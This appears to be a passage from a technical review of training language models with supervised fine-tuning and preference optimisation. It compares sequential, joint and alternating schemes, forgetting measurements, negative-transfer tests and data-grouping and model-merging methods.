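π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ · φ(x, y′))

Here φ(x, y) is a vector of features, with bounded norm, that describes the prompt and response. The features are fixed, so training adjusts only their weights θ. A real network fits this description if training updates only its last layer. Under this assumption, both losses are convex, and so is any weighted sum of them, so every local minimum is a global minimum. ALRIGHT's random choice gives the gradient of that sum on average, so the second theorem is an instance of a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, which also covers training on a summed loss. The guarantee therefore favours joint training in general and gives no reason to prefer alternation.

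The first theorem rests on an example with one parameter, one preference pair and one SFT example. The feature is −1 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one, so DPO always pushes θ down. The feature is 1 for the SFT answer and 0.5 for its alternative, so SFT always pushes θ up. With equal weights, the best compromise is θ = −5. A long DPO stage takes θ below −10. An equally long SFT stage then takes it above 0, where the gap exceeds 0.25 and grows with θ.

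This example is weaker evidence against sequential training than it seems. One loss always falls as θ rises and the other always rises, so every value of θ is Pareto optimal, including the one where the sequential run ends, though that value is not the best for the chosen weights. The run passed through the best value, θ = −5, on the way up, so a shorter SFT stage would have reached it. With more parameters, stopping early might not work, because the path between two minima can miss the best compromises. Still, the theorem rules out only training the second stage almost to convergence on data that contradict the first stage's data.

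The order of the stages also matters. Developers who fine-tune an already aligned model on new examples are running DPO and then SFT, but most developers building an assistant run SFT first. The two losses in the example are mirror images, so the same argument applies when SFT comes first, if the reference model stays fixed.

### How ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT work

At each step, ALRIGHT takes a DPO update with probability m and an SFT update otherwise, so at m = 0.75 about three in four updates are DPO. The choice does not depend on how well the model is doing on either objective.

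MAXRIGHT uses that information, at the price of some preparation:

1. Before the main run, train on each objective alone and record the lowest loss it reaches.
2. At each step of the main run, compute both losses on fresh batches and subtract the recorded minimum from each.
3. Multiply the DPO result by m and the SFT result by 1 − m, then update the model on whichever objective has the larger product.

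Suppose the recorded minima are 0.40 for DPO and 1.00 for SFT, the current losses are 0.60 and 1.30, and m is 0.5. The weighted shortfalls are then 0.10 and 0.15, so MAXRIGHT trains on SFT until its loss drops below 1.20, then switches to DPO. Over time, the two weighted shortfalls stay roughly equal. At m = 0.75, this keeps the DPO shortfall at about a third of the SFT shortfall. Balancing the shortfalls in this way is a different target from minimising a weighted sum, and the convergence theorem does not cover it.

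Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of compute. A lighter version computes both only every k steps and, in between, uses the last known value for the objective it is not training. Fernando and colleagues used k = 10 in their main runs. When they tried k = 1,000 on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, training oscillated between the objectives and drifted away from the balance point. Training on one objective for so long at a time had turned the run into a series of short sequential stages.

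### What the Llama experiment found

For the main experiment, Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The SFT data were 24,000 answers written by GPT-4, and the preference data were 6,000 pairs from a version of HH-RLHF. Sequential runs did SFT and then DPO, with four passes over the data split 3:1, 2:2 or 1:3 between them. Joint runs used m = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, equivalent to preference weights of 1/3, 1 and 3. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to HH-RLHF test prompts with the dataset's own chosen responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

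| Method | Mostly SFT | Equal | Mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 |
| Summed loss | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 |

Every joint run beat the matching sequential run by at least 18 points. The three joint methods have similar scores, and their ranking changes from column to column, so the table gives no reason to choose one over another on quality.

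Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied little. Sequential runs scored between 72.68% and 73.18%, and joint runs between 72.29% and 75.50%. ALRIGHT scored 2.8 points higher than sequential training in the DPO-heavy setting but slightly lower at equal weights, and MAXRIGHT scored lower than sequential training in the SFT-heavy setting. The paper describes the alternating methods as consistently better on MMLU, but its results do not support this.

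The joint methods do differ in training time, as they did in the team's billion-parameter runs. On the Llama model, the summed loss took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods added very little time. All the joint runs still needed a separate SFT run, because DPO requires a reference model, which the team made with four passes of SFT. MAXRIGHT also needs two preliminary runs, though their results can be reused for every choice of m.

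The sequential models' low win rates are odd. DPO came last in those runs and the test prompts came from the preference data, so any forgetting should have hurt the SFT objective, not performance on this test. In a similar experiment on Pythia-1B, also with SFT first, sequential training reached a better DPO loss than the joint methods. In the Llama runs, the sequential model was asked what goes in a tackle box and replied, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The joint models gave full, organised answers like those GPT-4 had written for the SFT data. These samples suggest that the DPO stage replaced the style learned from GPT-4, which the judge much preferred, with the casual style of HH-RLHF.

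That would be real forgetting, but two features of the set-up probably exaggerate it. The team used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for both stages. They also stopped joint runs once these came close enough to a reference set of good trade-offs, but didn't apply this rule to sequential runs. A lower learning rate or a shorter run in the DPO stage might have kept more of the SFT style. The win rate also isn't corrected for length, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

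### The case for SFT first

Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether one-stage methods need to run in a single stage. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a single dataset, UltraFeedback, using its chosen responses for SFT and its pairs for preference training. They tested ORPO and ASFT, a related method that scores each response separately, in three arrangements. Their main measure was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and the score is adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table shows win rates in percent.

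| Starting model | Loss in the preference run | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT term + preference term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| After SFT | SFT term + preference term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| After SFT | Preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

For comparison, SFT alone scored 6.7% and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4%. Results on ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts, follow much the same pattern, except that DPO (17.5%) scored higher than two-stage ORPO (15.3%).

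The first row is single-stage training as Hong, Lee and Thorne designed it, and the third is a conventional two-stage pipeline. In the second row, adding an SFT stage while keeping the SFT term in the loss lowered both scores slightly. The improvement in the third row came from dropping the SFT term in the second stage. The experiment therefore shows that ORPO works better when, after some SFT, at least one stretch of training is free of the SFT term, but not that two stages are better than one as such.

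To explain this, Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that ORPO's preference term already contains an SFT loss. With P_w and P_l for the per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, it expands to

L_OR = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log[ P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) ]

The first part is the SFT loss on the chosen response. ASFT's preference loss consists of only the first two parts. Adding a separate SFT term to either loss therefore counts the SFT loss twice, and the team suggests that the extra copy may be redundant.

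Redundancy can't fully explain the result, because dropping a merely redundant term should have made little difference, and dropping the SFT term raised ORPO's score by more than ten points. The gradients worked out earlier offer a better explanation. Take a pair with P_w = P_l = 0.1 and λ = 1. The preference term alone moves the parameters along 0.56 ∇log P_w − 0.56 ∇log P_l. Adding the SFT term changes the step to 1.56 ∇log P_w − 0.56 ∇log P_l, which puts nearly three times as much weight on imitating the chosen response as on avoiding the rejected one. As the model learns to rank the pair, the preference part shrinks and the imbalance grows. On this reading, the SFT term interferes with the preference objective because of its size, even if the two gradients aren't opposed.

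For the one-stage runs, the team tried values of the preference weight λ from 0.1 to 1.0, and the largest worked best. The optimum may therefore lie above 1.0, and a one-stage run with a larger λ could have closed part of the gap.

The result is also limited in scope, because ORPO and ASFT have no reference model and the study did not try adding an SFT term to DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues did, with good results, but their chosen responses were maths solutions known to be correct, while a chosen response in UltraFeedback only scored higher than the rejected one. Extra imitation is likely to help more when the chosen responses are known to be correct.

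### How much SFT is enough

If SFT comes first, it can use little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, then ran eight preference methods from each checkpoint and from the base model. Results were clearly worse when starting from the base model. But with 5 to 10% of the SFT data, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. Below 5%, DPO and IPO (a similar loss that also uses a reference model) held up best.

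These figures come only from AlpacaEval 2, which mostly rewards clear, helpful answers to everyday requests. Abilities that the SFT data are meant to teach directly, such as a tool-calling format or specialist knowledge, could well need more.

Once every method had its own SFT stage, the choice of preference loss mattered less than the original papers suggested. Adding a scaling factor β to ORPO and ASFT, like the one in DPO, and tuning it raised their scores on Llama 3.1 8B by about 3.5 and 8.3 points. At that size, methods that compare the two responses, such as DPO and ORPO, beat those that score each response separately, such as ASFT. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all the methods won over 90% of comparisons.

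### Reconciling the two

The most important difference between the studies is probably the data. Fernando and colleagues used two datasets that teach different styles, so a second stage on preference pairs alone could undo the first. Gorbatovski and colleagues used one dataset throughout. The responses their model learned to imitate during SFT were also the preferred responses in the second stage, which left much less to forget. Both results could be explained if dropping the SFT signal is safe when the preference data still carry what SFT taught and harmful otherwise. No experiment has tested this directly by running both designs on both kinds of data.

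Learning rates differ almost as much. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT at 6 × 10⁻⁶ and got the best results from two-stage ORPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twelfth of that. Fernando and colleagues did not lower the rate between stages. LoRA tolerates higher rates than full fine-tuning, so the absolute rates can't be compared, but the drop between stages can be. A separate preference stage can have its own learning rate, whereas a single run needs one schedule that suits both objectives. The best rate for one-stage ORPO was 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate that suited the preference term alone.

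The studies also use different measures. One is a plain win rate against HH-RLHF's chosen responses, which are often short and sometimes poor, so a model scores higher if it writes like GPT-4. The other is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, which is a harder test and gives less credit for detail. The 18-point margin for joint training might be smaller on the second measure.

Fernando and colleagues' theorem is about DPO followed by SFT, but their Llama experiments and all of Gorbatovski and colleagues' two-stage experiments did SFT first.

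Neither team measured the inner product of the SFT and preference gradients during training, so neither result shows that the losing method lost because of gradient conflict. Fernando and colleagues looked for contradictions in their data by matching each preference prompt with the most similar SFT prompt and comparing the responses. Even the closest prompts tended to be more alike in sentence structure than in meaning. Some similar prompts had very different answers, but the team calls this evidence less conclusive than in their constructed example. Differences in text are also only a rough guide to differences in gradients. Overtraining in the second stage would explain their result without any gradient conflict, and an oversized SFT term would explain the other team's.

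### ORPO's early results

ORPO became known as a substitute for two-stage training in 2024, when Hong and colleagues reported large gains over SFT followed by DPO. On the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares a model with an older OpenAI model, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT and DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, without length control, the figures were 6.35% and 0.78%. Llama-2 7B trained with ORPO scored 9.44% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of Meta's own 13-billion-parameter chat model at 7.70%. The best ORPO-trained Mistral 7B model scored 12.20%, against 10.99% for Zephyr β, which was trained from the same base model with SFT and then DPO. The Mistral ORPO model also scored 7.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

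In smaller experiments, ORPO's advantage over DPO depended on model size. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's 41.7% of the time at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the rate rose less, from 48.8% to 57.8%.

The weak point of these comparisons is the two-stage baseline. DPO hardly improved Phi-2, and the team could not evaluate the output of the Llama-2 model they trained with SFT and DPO. A two-stage pipeline that fails this badly was probably set up wrongly, so beating it is weak evidence for training in one stage. Zephyr is a fairer baseline, and there the margin was about one point. With tuned baselines, Gorbatovski and colleagues found DPO almost nine points ahead of one-stage ORPO. These results do not affect ORPO's savings in memory and computation.

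### When to hand over from SFT to DPO

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, varied when training switches from SFT to DPO. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT only, 89.46% with DPO only, 89.77% when DPO took over after three passes of SFT, and 90.05% when it took over after nine. They ran each setting once, so they treat differences this small as descriptive.

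The task makes close agreement almost inevitable. The model has two possible outputs, and each preference pair consists of the right label, which is preferred, and the wrong one. Let z be the score (logit) the model gives the right label minus the score it gives the wrong one. The SFT loss is then −log σ(z), and the DPO loss is −log σ(βz), with a constant subtracted from z if there is a reference model. Both gradients are positive multiples of −∇z, so they point in the same direction on any single example. The experiment confirms that stage order hardly matters when the objectives agree, but it can't show what happens when they differ, as they usually do for open-ended answers.

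The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affected results more than the choice of objective. Full fine-tuning scored about two points higher than LoRA under SFT and 1.6 points higher under DPO. Comparisons of one stage with two should therefore use the same fine-tuning method for both.

### How much each stage forgets

Recent measurements suggest that SFT erodes a model's existing capabilities more than preference training does, although the usual argument for joint training is that a preference stage erodes what SFT taught. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven released chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, and tracked changes in knowledge, default behaviour and reliability in carrying out instructions. In a comparison under matched training conditions, SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the starting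 model, while DPO lowered them by less than 3%.

Running DPO after SFT also recovered some of the performance lost during SFT. In the Llama models, SFT on legal data lowered instruction-following by 13.5%, and a later DPO stage reduced the drop to 1.7%. The sequential Llama runs of Fernando and colleagues showed the reverse pattern. The starting models explain some of the difference. A released chat model already has useful behaviors, which new SFT data can overwrite and preference pairs can restore. A base model has few of these behaviors and acquires them during SFT.

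However, applying DPO directly to the released models reduced refusals of unsafe requests by about 1% for Qwen models and 7% for Llama models. A low average loss can hide a loss in the behaviour that matters to a safety team.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make a similar point about averages. If a model forgets one fact and learns another, its accuracy stays the same, so they count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, then subtract the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, a model that guessed at random on two-option questions both times would appear to forget a quarter of them.

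One study of almost 30 combinations of model and training method found mostly low to moderate forgetting of pretrained knowledge. Instruction tuning reduced performance most on questions about culture and general knowledge and clearly improved it in mathematics, and larger models forgot less. The study describes this forgetting as far milder than the literature on sequential training suggests, and it classes the two-point MMLU loss reported by Fernando and colleagues as low. Catastrophic loss of knowledge is therefore a weak reason for merging the stages. Loss of a style or format taught by SFT is a better reason, though a multiple-choice test would not detect that loss.

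### What developers do

Fernando and colleagues mention that Phi-3 and Llama 3, like Mistral's recent small models, went through SFT and then DPO. Developers who combine the losses tend to do so in the second stage, after ordinary SFT.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Marco-o1 v2* why Alibaba's team chose this arrangement for small reasoning models. When they ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on long worked solutions, the model began to repeat its reasoning without reaching an answer. On an English instruction-following test, the share of prompts with no usable answer rose from 1.7% to 90.9%, and the score fell from 76.6 to 6.3. Using pairs with shorter solutions and a version of DPO that tolerates mislabelled pairs raised the score to 66.4. Adding an SFT term with equal weight raised it further to 78.9 and cut unanswered prompts to 1.9%. The team attributes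 the original collapse partly to forgetting, citing Fernando and colleagues.

The SFT term did not help on every test. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, stayed at 48.6%. On 60 problems from AIME, a harder competition, accuracy fell from 15% to 10%, or three problems. After one further fix, the finished model scored 51.0% on MATH and 77.2 on the English test, while the SFT-only model scored 51.4% and 76.6. The SFT term had reversed the decline caused by DPO, but on these tests the whole preference stage added almost nothing to SFT alone.

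Separate stages also have a practical advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. Preference data change often, as developers collect new comparisons or revise a safety policy. After each change, a team using two stages can keep its SFT checkpoint and repeat only the second stage, while a team using one stage has to train on all the data again.

### A decision procedure

A team with the resources should run both designs on its own data and put the same effort into tuning each, since poorly tuned baselines have distorted this comparison before. For other teams, the following steps fit the evidence so far.

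1. Check what the starting model can already do. If it is a released chat model, begin with preference training alone and add SFT only for skills it lacks, because SFT is the stage more likely to overwrite existing behaviour. Test refusals separately. If it is a base model, include SFT in some form.

2. Compare the SFT examples with the chosen responses. If they come from the same dataset or teach the same style, use two stages. Keep SFT short, then train on a pairwise preference loss without an SFT term, starting at about a tenth of the SFT learning rate.

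3. If the two datasets teach different things and the model needs both, still try two stages first, with the lower learning rate. During the second stage, measure the loss on SFT examples held out from training and read some of the model's answers. If the loss climbs or the answers lose their format, mix SFT batches into the preference stage or train jointly from the start. Alternating batches is the cheaper way to do either.

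4. Watch the log-probability of the chosen responses and the share of unfinished answers. If the first falls sharply or the second rises, and the chosen responses are good enough to imitate, add an SFT term to DPO. Verified solutions to maths problems are the clearest case. If the chosen responses are merely the better of two weak answers, improve the pairs instead.

5. Choose joint training from the outset if the goal is a particular balance between the objectives, or a family of models with different balances. The weight then controls the balance directly, whereas the length of each stage controls it only loosely.

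6. Choose ORPO in one stage if memory is too short for a reference model and there is time for only one run. Try preference weights above 1 before settling for the result, and expect to give up some quality compared with a well-tuned two-stage run.

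## Choosing data that can be trained together

Whether SFT and preference training harm each other depends on the datasets as well as the losses. Even after deciding on a joint run, a team has to choose its example answers and preference pairs, and a bad combination produces negative transfer. Testing for negative transfer requires care because there are several ways to train on an objective "alone", and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

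### A test for negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define a negative transfer gap:

gap = R_T(A(S, T)) − R_T(A(∅, T))

T is the data for the objective of interest, S is the data for the other objective, and A is the training method. R_T is the expected loss on new data for the objective of interest, and ∅ stands for training without S. The gap is R_T after training with S minus R_T after training without it, so a positive gap means negative transfer. A single-stage run has two gaps, one for each objective, and they can differ in sign.

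Method A is the same in both terms. Wang and colleagues point out that a comparison with the best possible method for T alone would mix the effect of the extra data with the effect of changing the method. For instance, if a joint ORPO run loses to a well-tuned DPO run, the SFT data may not be the cause.

The gap for the preference objective comes from comparing the joint run with a repeat that has the SFT loss switched off. Both runs need the same starting checkpoint and, for DPO, the same reference model. The gap for the SFT objective comes from comparing the joint run with a repeat that has the preference loss switched off. The SFT comparison uses the SFT loss on example answers held out from training, and the preference comparison uses the preference loss and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

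Joint and single-objective runs should match in the examples and updates each objective gets, not in their totals. With a summed loss, the single-objective run can use the same batches and drop one of the two losses. In an alternating run of 20,000 updates, each objective gets about 10,000, so each single-objective run should also have 10,000. Its learning-rate schedule should be set to end there, not cut off halfway through a longer one. Because a joint run has an extra setting to tune, the preference weight, every design should get the same total number of tuning runs.

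Suppose a team alternates between SFT and DPO for 20,000 updates, using one SFT example or one DPO preference pair per update, and compares the result with 20,000 updates of DPO alone. These figures are invented.

| Run | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Held-out preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone, full length | 0 | 20,000 | 0.56 |
| Joint | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.59 |
| DPO alone, matched | 0 | 10,000 | 0.60 |

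The joint run is 0.03 worse than the full-length run but 0.01 better than the matched run, so the SFT data did no harm and the whole deficit came from training on half as many preference pairs. A longer joint run would probably remove that deficit, but it might not remove one caused by interference.

Even the small advantage may be noise. If three random seeds give differences of −0.010, +0.005 and −0.025, the mean is −0.010 with a standard error of about 0.009, which is consistent with no transfer in either direction.

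The choice of baseline can change whether joint training appears to help. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained small vision networks on up to five tasks. Networks trained on four tasks had a 10.7% higher loss, on average, than four single-task networks of the same size, but a 4.9% lower loss than four single-task networks that were each a quarter of the size. The four full-size networks together use four times as much computation as the joint network, while the four smaller ones use the same amount.

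The rule for picking a checkpoint also affects how training methods compare. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) compared plain joint training with three methods meant to improve it. When the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was kept, one of the three sometimes did worse than plain joint training. When every model was trained for 100 passes without early stopping, all three clearly beat it.

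### Which tasks help each other

Standley and colleagues also looked for patterns in which tasks combine well. They trained a network on every subset of the five tasks, using Taskonomy, a collection of about 4 million indoor images. The results suggest that intuition is an unreliable guide to which tasks to combine. For example, estimating depth and estimating surface orientation are both three-dimensional tasks, yet they were not an especially good pair in the small network.

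The relationships between tasks also changed with network size. Adding semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel by type of object) made edge detection 35% worse in a network of about 4 million parameters and 28% better in one of 16.5 million. Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between the effects at the two sizes was only 0.08. A data mixture tested on a small language model may therefore behave differently on the full-sized one, though language models might be more consistent than these networks.

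Transfer was also lopsided. Adding the surface-orientation task improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but surface orientation itself tended to get worse. Both gaps need measuring because an average over the two objectives could look fine even if joint training improved one and harmed the other.

Training every subset is expensive, so Fifty and colleagues developed a measure that needs only one joint run. At a given step, they update the shared parameters on task i alone and check what happens to the loss of task j on the same batch:

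Z_(i→j) = 1 − L_j(θ after a step on i) / L_j(θ)

They then undo the trial step and continue training. A positive value means the step on i lowered the loss on j. They average this look-ahead affinity over training and use it to choose the groups.

To first order, the affinity Z_(i→j) is the step size times the inner product of the two gradients, divided by L_j. The inner product is the same in both directions, so affinity differs by direction only when the two losses differ. In the earlier two-parameter example, a step on either objective raises the other's loss by 0.02. If the preference loss is 0.69 and the SFT loss is 1.50, the affinity is −0.029 from SFT to preferences and −0.013 from preferences to SFT. Because affinity is computed from the actual loss after the step, it also includes the effect of curvature, which the inner product leaves out.

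On Taskonomy, networks trained on the groups chosen this way had a total test loss 10.0% lower than one network trained on all five tasks, and 1.5% lower than separate networks for each task. Grouping by gradient cosine did equally well on Taskonomy but worse on CelebA, a dataset of faces labelled with attributes. Affinity was not a reliable guide for every task. Fifty and colleagues used it to choose a training partner for each of nine facial attributes, and their choice was the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one.

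The measure also depends on when in training it is taken. In the first steps, all the tasks seemed to help each other about equally, and differences appeared only later. Measuring every tenth step worked as well as measuring every step, but using only the first quarter of training gave worse groups. Doubling the learning rate also changed which groups were best. A short pilot with different settings is therefore weak evidence about the real run.

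With two objectives, there is only one grouping decision to make, but the same measure could be applied within them by treating each source of example answers (general chat, code, refusals) as a task and recording its effect on the held-out preference loss. A source that keeps raising that loss is a candidate for removal, and a pair of runs with and without it can show whether removing it helps. This would extend the method, which Fifty and colleagues tested only on images.

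### From vision to language models

Networks for vision tasks usually share most of their layers and have a separate output layer for each task, whereas a language model shares all of its layers and produces text for every task. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, tested whether this difference matters. They fine-tuned T5, an early text-to-text model, in both designs on two collections of language tasks, with three seeds per setting.

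The model design made little difference to how joint training affected scores. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, joint training lowered average scores by about 2.5% in both designs. On DecaNLP, which also includes translation, summarisation and question answering, it raised them by about 8 to 10% in both. Most individual tasks also gained or lost similar amounts in the two designs. In the text-to-text model, joint training on GLUE raised accuracy on RTE, a textual entailment task, from 59.3% to 68.5%, but lowered it on MNLI, a similar task, from 80.6% to 79.0%.

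As in the vision studies, joint training can help or hurt depending on the combination of tasks, but gradient conflict was only weakly linked to results. Mueller and colleagues measured differences in gradient size as well as direction, and found that the model's design affected conflict but had little effect on transfer. Their text-to-text tasks shared a single loss function, whereas SFT and DPO have different ones, so their results apply more to mixing SFT datasets than to adding preference pairs.

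### Do tasks conflict under SFT and coexist under reinforcement learning?

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) argues that the loss determines whether tasks can share a model. It compares SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on mathematics, science, logic and code, either mixed together or one after another. The table shows accuracy in percent for the smaller model, trained with LoRA.

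| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| GRPO, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| GRPO, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Training on a single task showed the same contrast. SFT raised accuracy on the trained task by 4.0 points on average and lowered it on the others by 5.1, while GRPO raised it by 6.8 points on the trained task and 2.3 on the others.

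The proposed explanation starts from how GRPO weights answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers and each receives a reward. An answer's advantage A_k is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Write S_k for the gradient of the log-probability of answer k. The model then moves along

g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k

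Each S_k is the sum of the group's mean gradient S̄ and a remainder δ_k. The advantages sum to zero, so the S̄ terms cancel and only the remainders contribute to the update. If gradients from all tasks share one dominant direction, GRPO cancels it, while SFT keeps it because SFT only raises the probability of its examples. Zhu and colleagues argue that the remainders are small and nearly orthogonal across tasks, so a step on one task has little effect on another.

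Their measurements are consistent with this. The cosine similarity between the total parameter changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with an absolute value of 0.1 to 1 under SFT. The GRPO changes were also more than 200 times smaller than the SFT changes.

The theory does not show that interference under SFT is actually large, because its main theorem gives only upper bounds on the inner product between two tasks' gradients. The bound is higher for SFT, where it depends on the full length of the gradients, than for GRPO, where it depends only on their variation within a group.

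Another argument does give a lower bound on the cosine between the gradients of two SFT tasks, but it assumes that every gradient equals the same vector μ plus a much shorter remainder. If the remainder is a tenth as long as μ, the cosine must be at least 0.65. The measured cosine was about 0.1, which would fit remainders roughly three times as long as μ if the gradients were otherwise unrelated.

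A shared direction also makes the cosine positive, which is the opposite of gradient conflict. To first order, a step on one task then lowers the loss on the other. Zhu and colleagues report that a few SFT updates, such as those for maths and code, pointed in opposite directions, which the shared direction cannot explain. The damage to other tasks more likely comes from the size of the SFT updates, or from answers that lower the training loss without making the model more accurate.

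The collapse occurred when SFT tasks followed one another or when the team merged separately trained models, but not in joint training. With full fine-tuning of the smaller model, mixed SFT scored within 1.4 points of single-task SFT on all six benchmarks, and at 7 billion parameters it scored higher on five of the six. With LoRA, the largest shortfall was 4.6 points, on a science test. By the test for negative transfer, these SFT tasks are mostly compatible when trained together, so the study is better evidence about forgetting than about interference in a single run.

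SFT and GRPO differed in more than the loss. SFT used different datasets for maths and code, and its learning rate was about three times as high on every task. Tasks can conflict under reinforcement learning too. When the team merged a model trained on logic games such as Sudoku with the maths model, performance fell by 4.0% on maths and 6.0% on games.

### What this might mean for preference pairs

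Zhu and colleagues tested GRPO and another reinforcement learning method, PPO, but not DPO. What follows is an inference from their mechanism.

When a group has two answers, one right and one wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the GRPO step follows half of S_1 − S_2. DPO moves along g_w − g_l, which has the same form. The subtraction cancels any component that g_w and g_l share equally. If SFT gradients consist largely of that shared component, SFT and DPO gradients from separate datasets should be nearly orthogonal, so they would neither help nor hinder each other much.

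The cancellation is easily lost, though. GRPO compares answers that the model has just written, while preference pairs often come from other models and differ in length and style. If each token contributes the same shared vector m, and the chosen and rejected responses have 200 and 300 tokens, the difference contains −100m, which opposes SFT's movement along +m. If the chosen response is longer, the remainder helps SFT instead. Matching the lengths of chosen and rejected responses would be a simple precaution. ORPO averages over tokens, which removes the effect of length, but it weights the two responses unequally whenever their probabilities differ.

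Near-right angles would not guarantee a good outcome either. Bhandari and colleagues found such angles between two DPO objectives and still saw forgetting. Subtracting what two responses have in common can also push probability towards a third response, as the "No" and "Never" experiment showed. A combined loss still contains the SFT term, which keeps the shared direction in full.

### Splitting the data and merging the models

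If some datasets do pull in different directions, a team can train on them separately and combine the resulting models. Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, propose a way to do this called MERIT, which they published in June 2026:

1. Start from a checkpoint that already follows instructions reasonably well. Estimate each dataset's gradient there from up to 200 examples.
2. Compute the cosine between every pair of datasets, and use principal component analysis to find the main axes along which the datasets disagree.
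3. Split the datasets at the median of each axis, keeping the groups about equal in size. One axis gives two groups, two give four and three give eight.
4. Train a separate copy of the model on each group.
5. Average the copies' parameters, weighting each by the number of tokens it trained on.

They tested MERIT on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model for images and text, using 136 instruction tasks and the same total amount of training for each method. The average score on eight benchmarks was 54.3 after ordinary joint training and 57.0 after MERIT with eight groups. Eight random groups scored 54.5, so the choice of groups accounted for nearly all of the gain. Averaging two models that had each trained on all the data scored 55.4.

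About four fifths of the improvement came from two benchmarks, one for reading text in images and one for open-ended conversation. Joint training lowered the conversation score from 53.2 to 41.9 because the model learned to give short answers, while MERIT kept it at 52.0. Part of the reason may be that averaging keeps a model close to its starting point. After one pass over the data, the merged model had moved less than half as far as the jointly trained one, and its training loss was 1.17, compared with 0.56 for the jointly trained model. Staying close helps preserve existing abilities, but it could be a drawback when the training data contain behaviour that the model needs to learn.

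The gains were smaller elsewhere. For 7-billion-parameter models with 1.6 million examples, the average rose from 54.9 to 55.4 in one comparison and from 60.9 to 61.5 in another. With 66 text-only tasks, MERIT scored 58.4, joint training 57.6 and four random groups 58.3. Measuring gradient similarity therefore improved on random splitting by only 0.1 points in the setting closest to ordinary language-model training.

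Merging can also fail badly. When Zhu and colleagues averaged their four single-task SFT models, the result kept only about two thirds of the single-task performance. Choi and Kim checked that the loss never rose above a straight line between its end values as they moved from one of their models to another. A team should run the same check before relying on a merge. All of Choi and Kim's groups used SFT, so an SFT model and a DPO model may not merge as well.

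### When a small dataset gets swamped

An objective can suffer simply because it has far less data than the other. The clearest demonstration comes from outside language modelling. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained small networks to predict properties of alloys from their composition, with 52,388 samples for electrical resistivity and 800 for hardness. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0002, which is a right angle for practical purposes. (The paper's abstract speaks of angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but these would mean clearly positive cosines, and the measurements don't show them.)

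Kang then varied the amount of resistivity data while keeping all the hardness data. The second column gives R², the share of the variation in hardness that the model explained, averaged over five seeds.

| Resistivity samples | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

A network trained on hardness alone reached an R² of 0.832, so a moderate amount of data for the other task may have helped, while a large amount clearly hurt. What the network learned from resistivity was still useful for hardness. When Kang trained the shared layers on resistivity, froze them and then trained only the output layers on hardness, R² was 0.860. The harm arose when both tasks competed to shape the shared layers.

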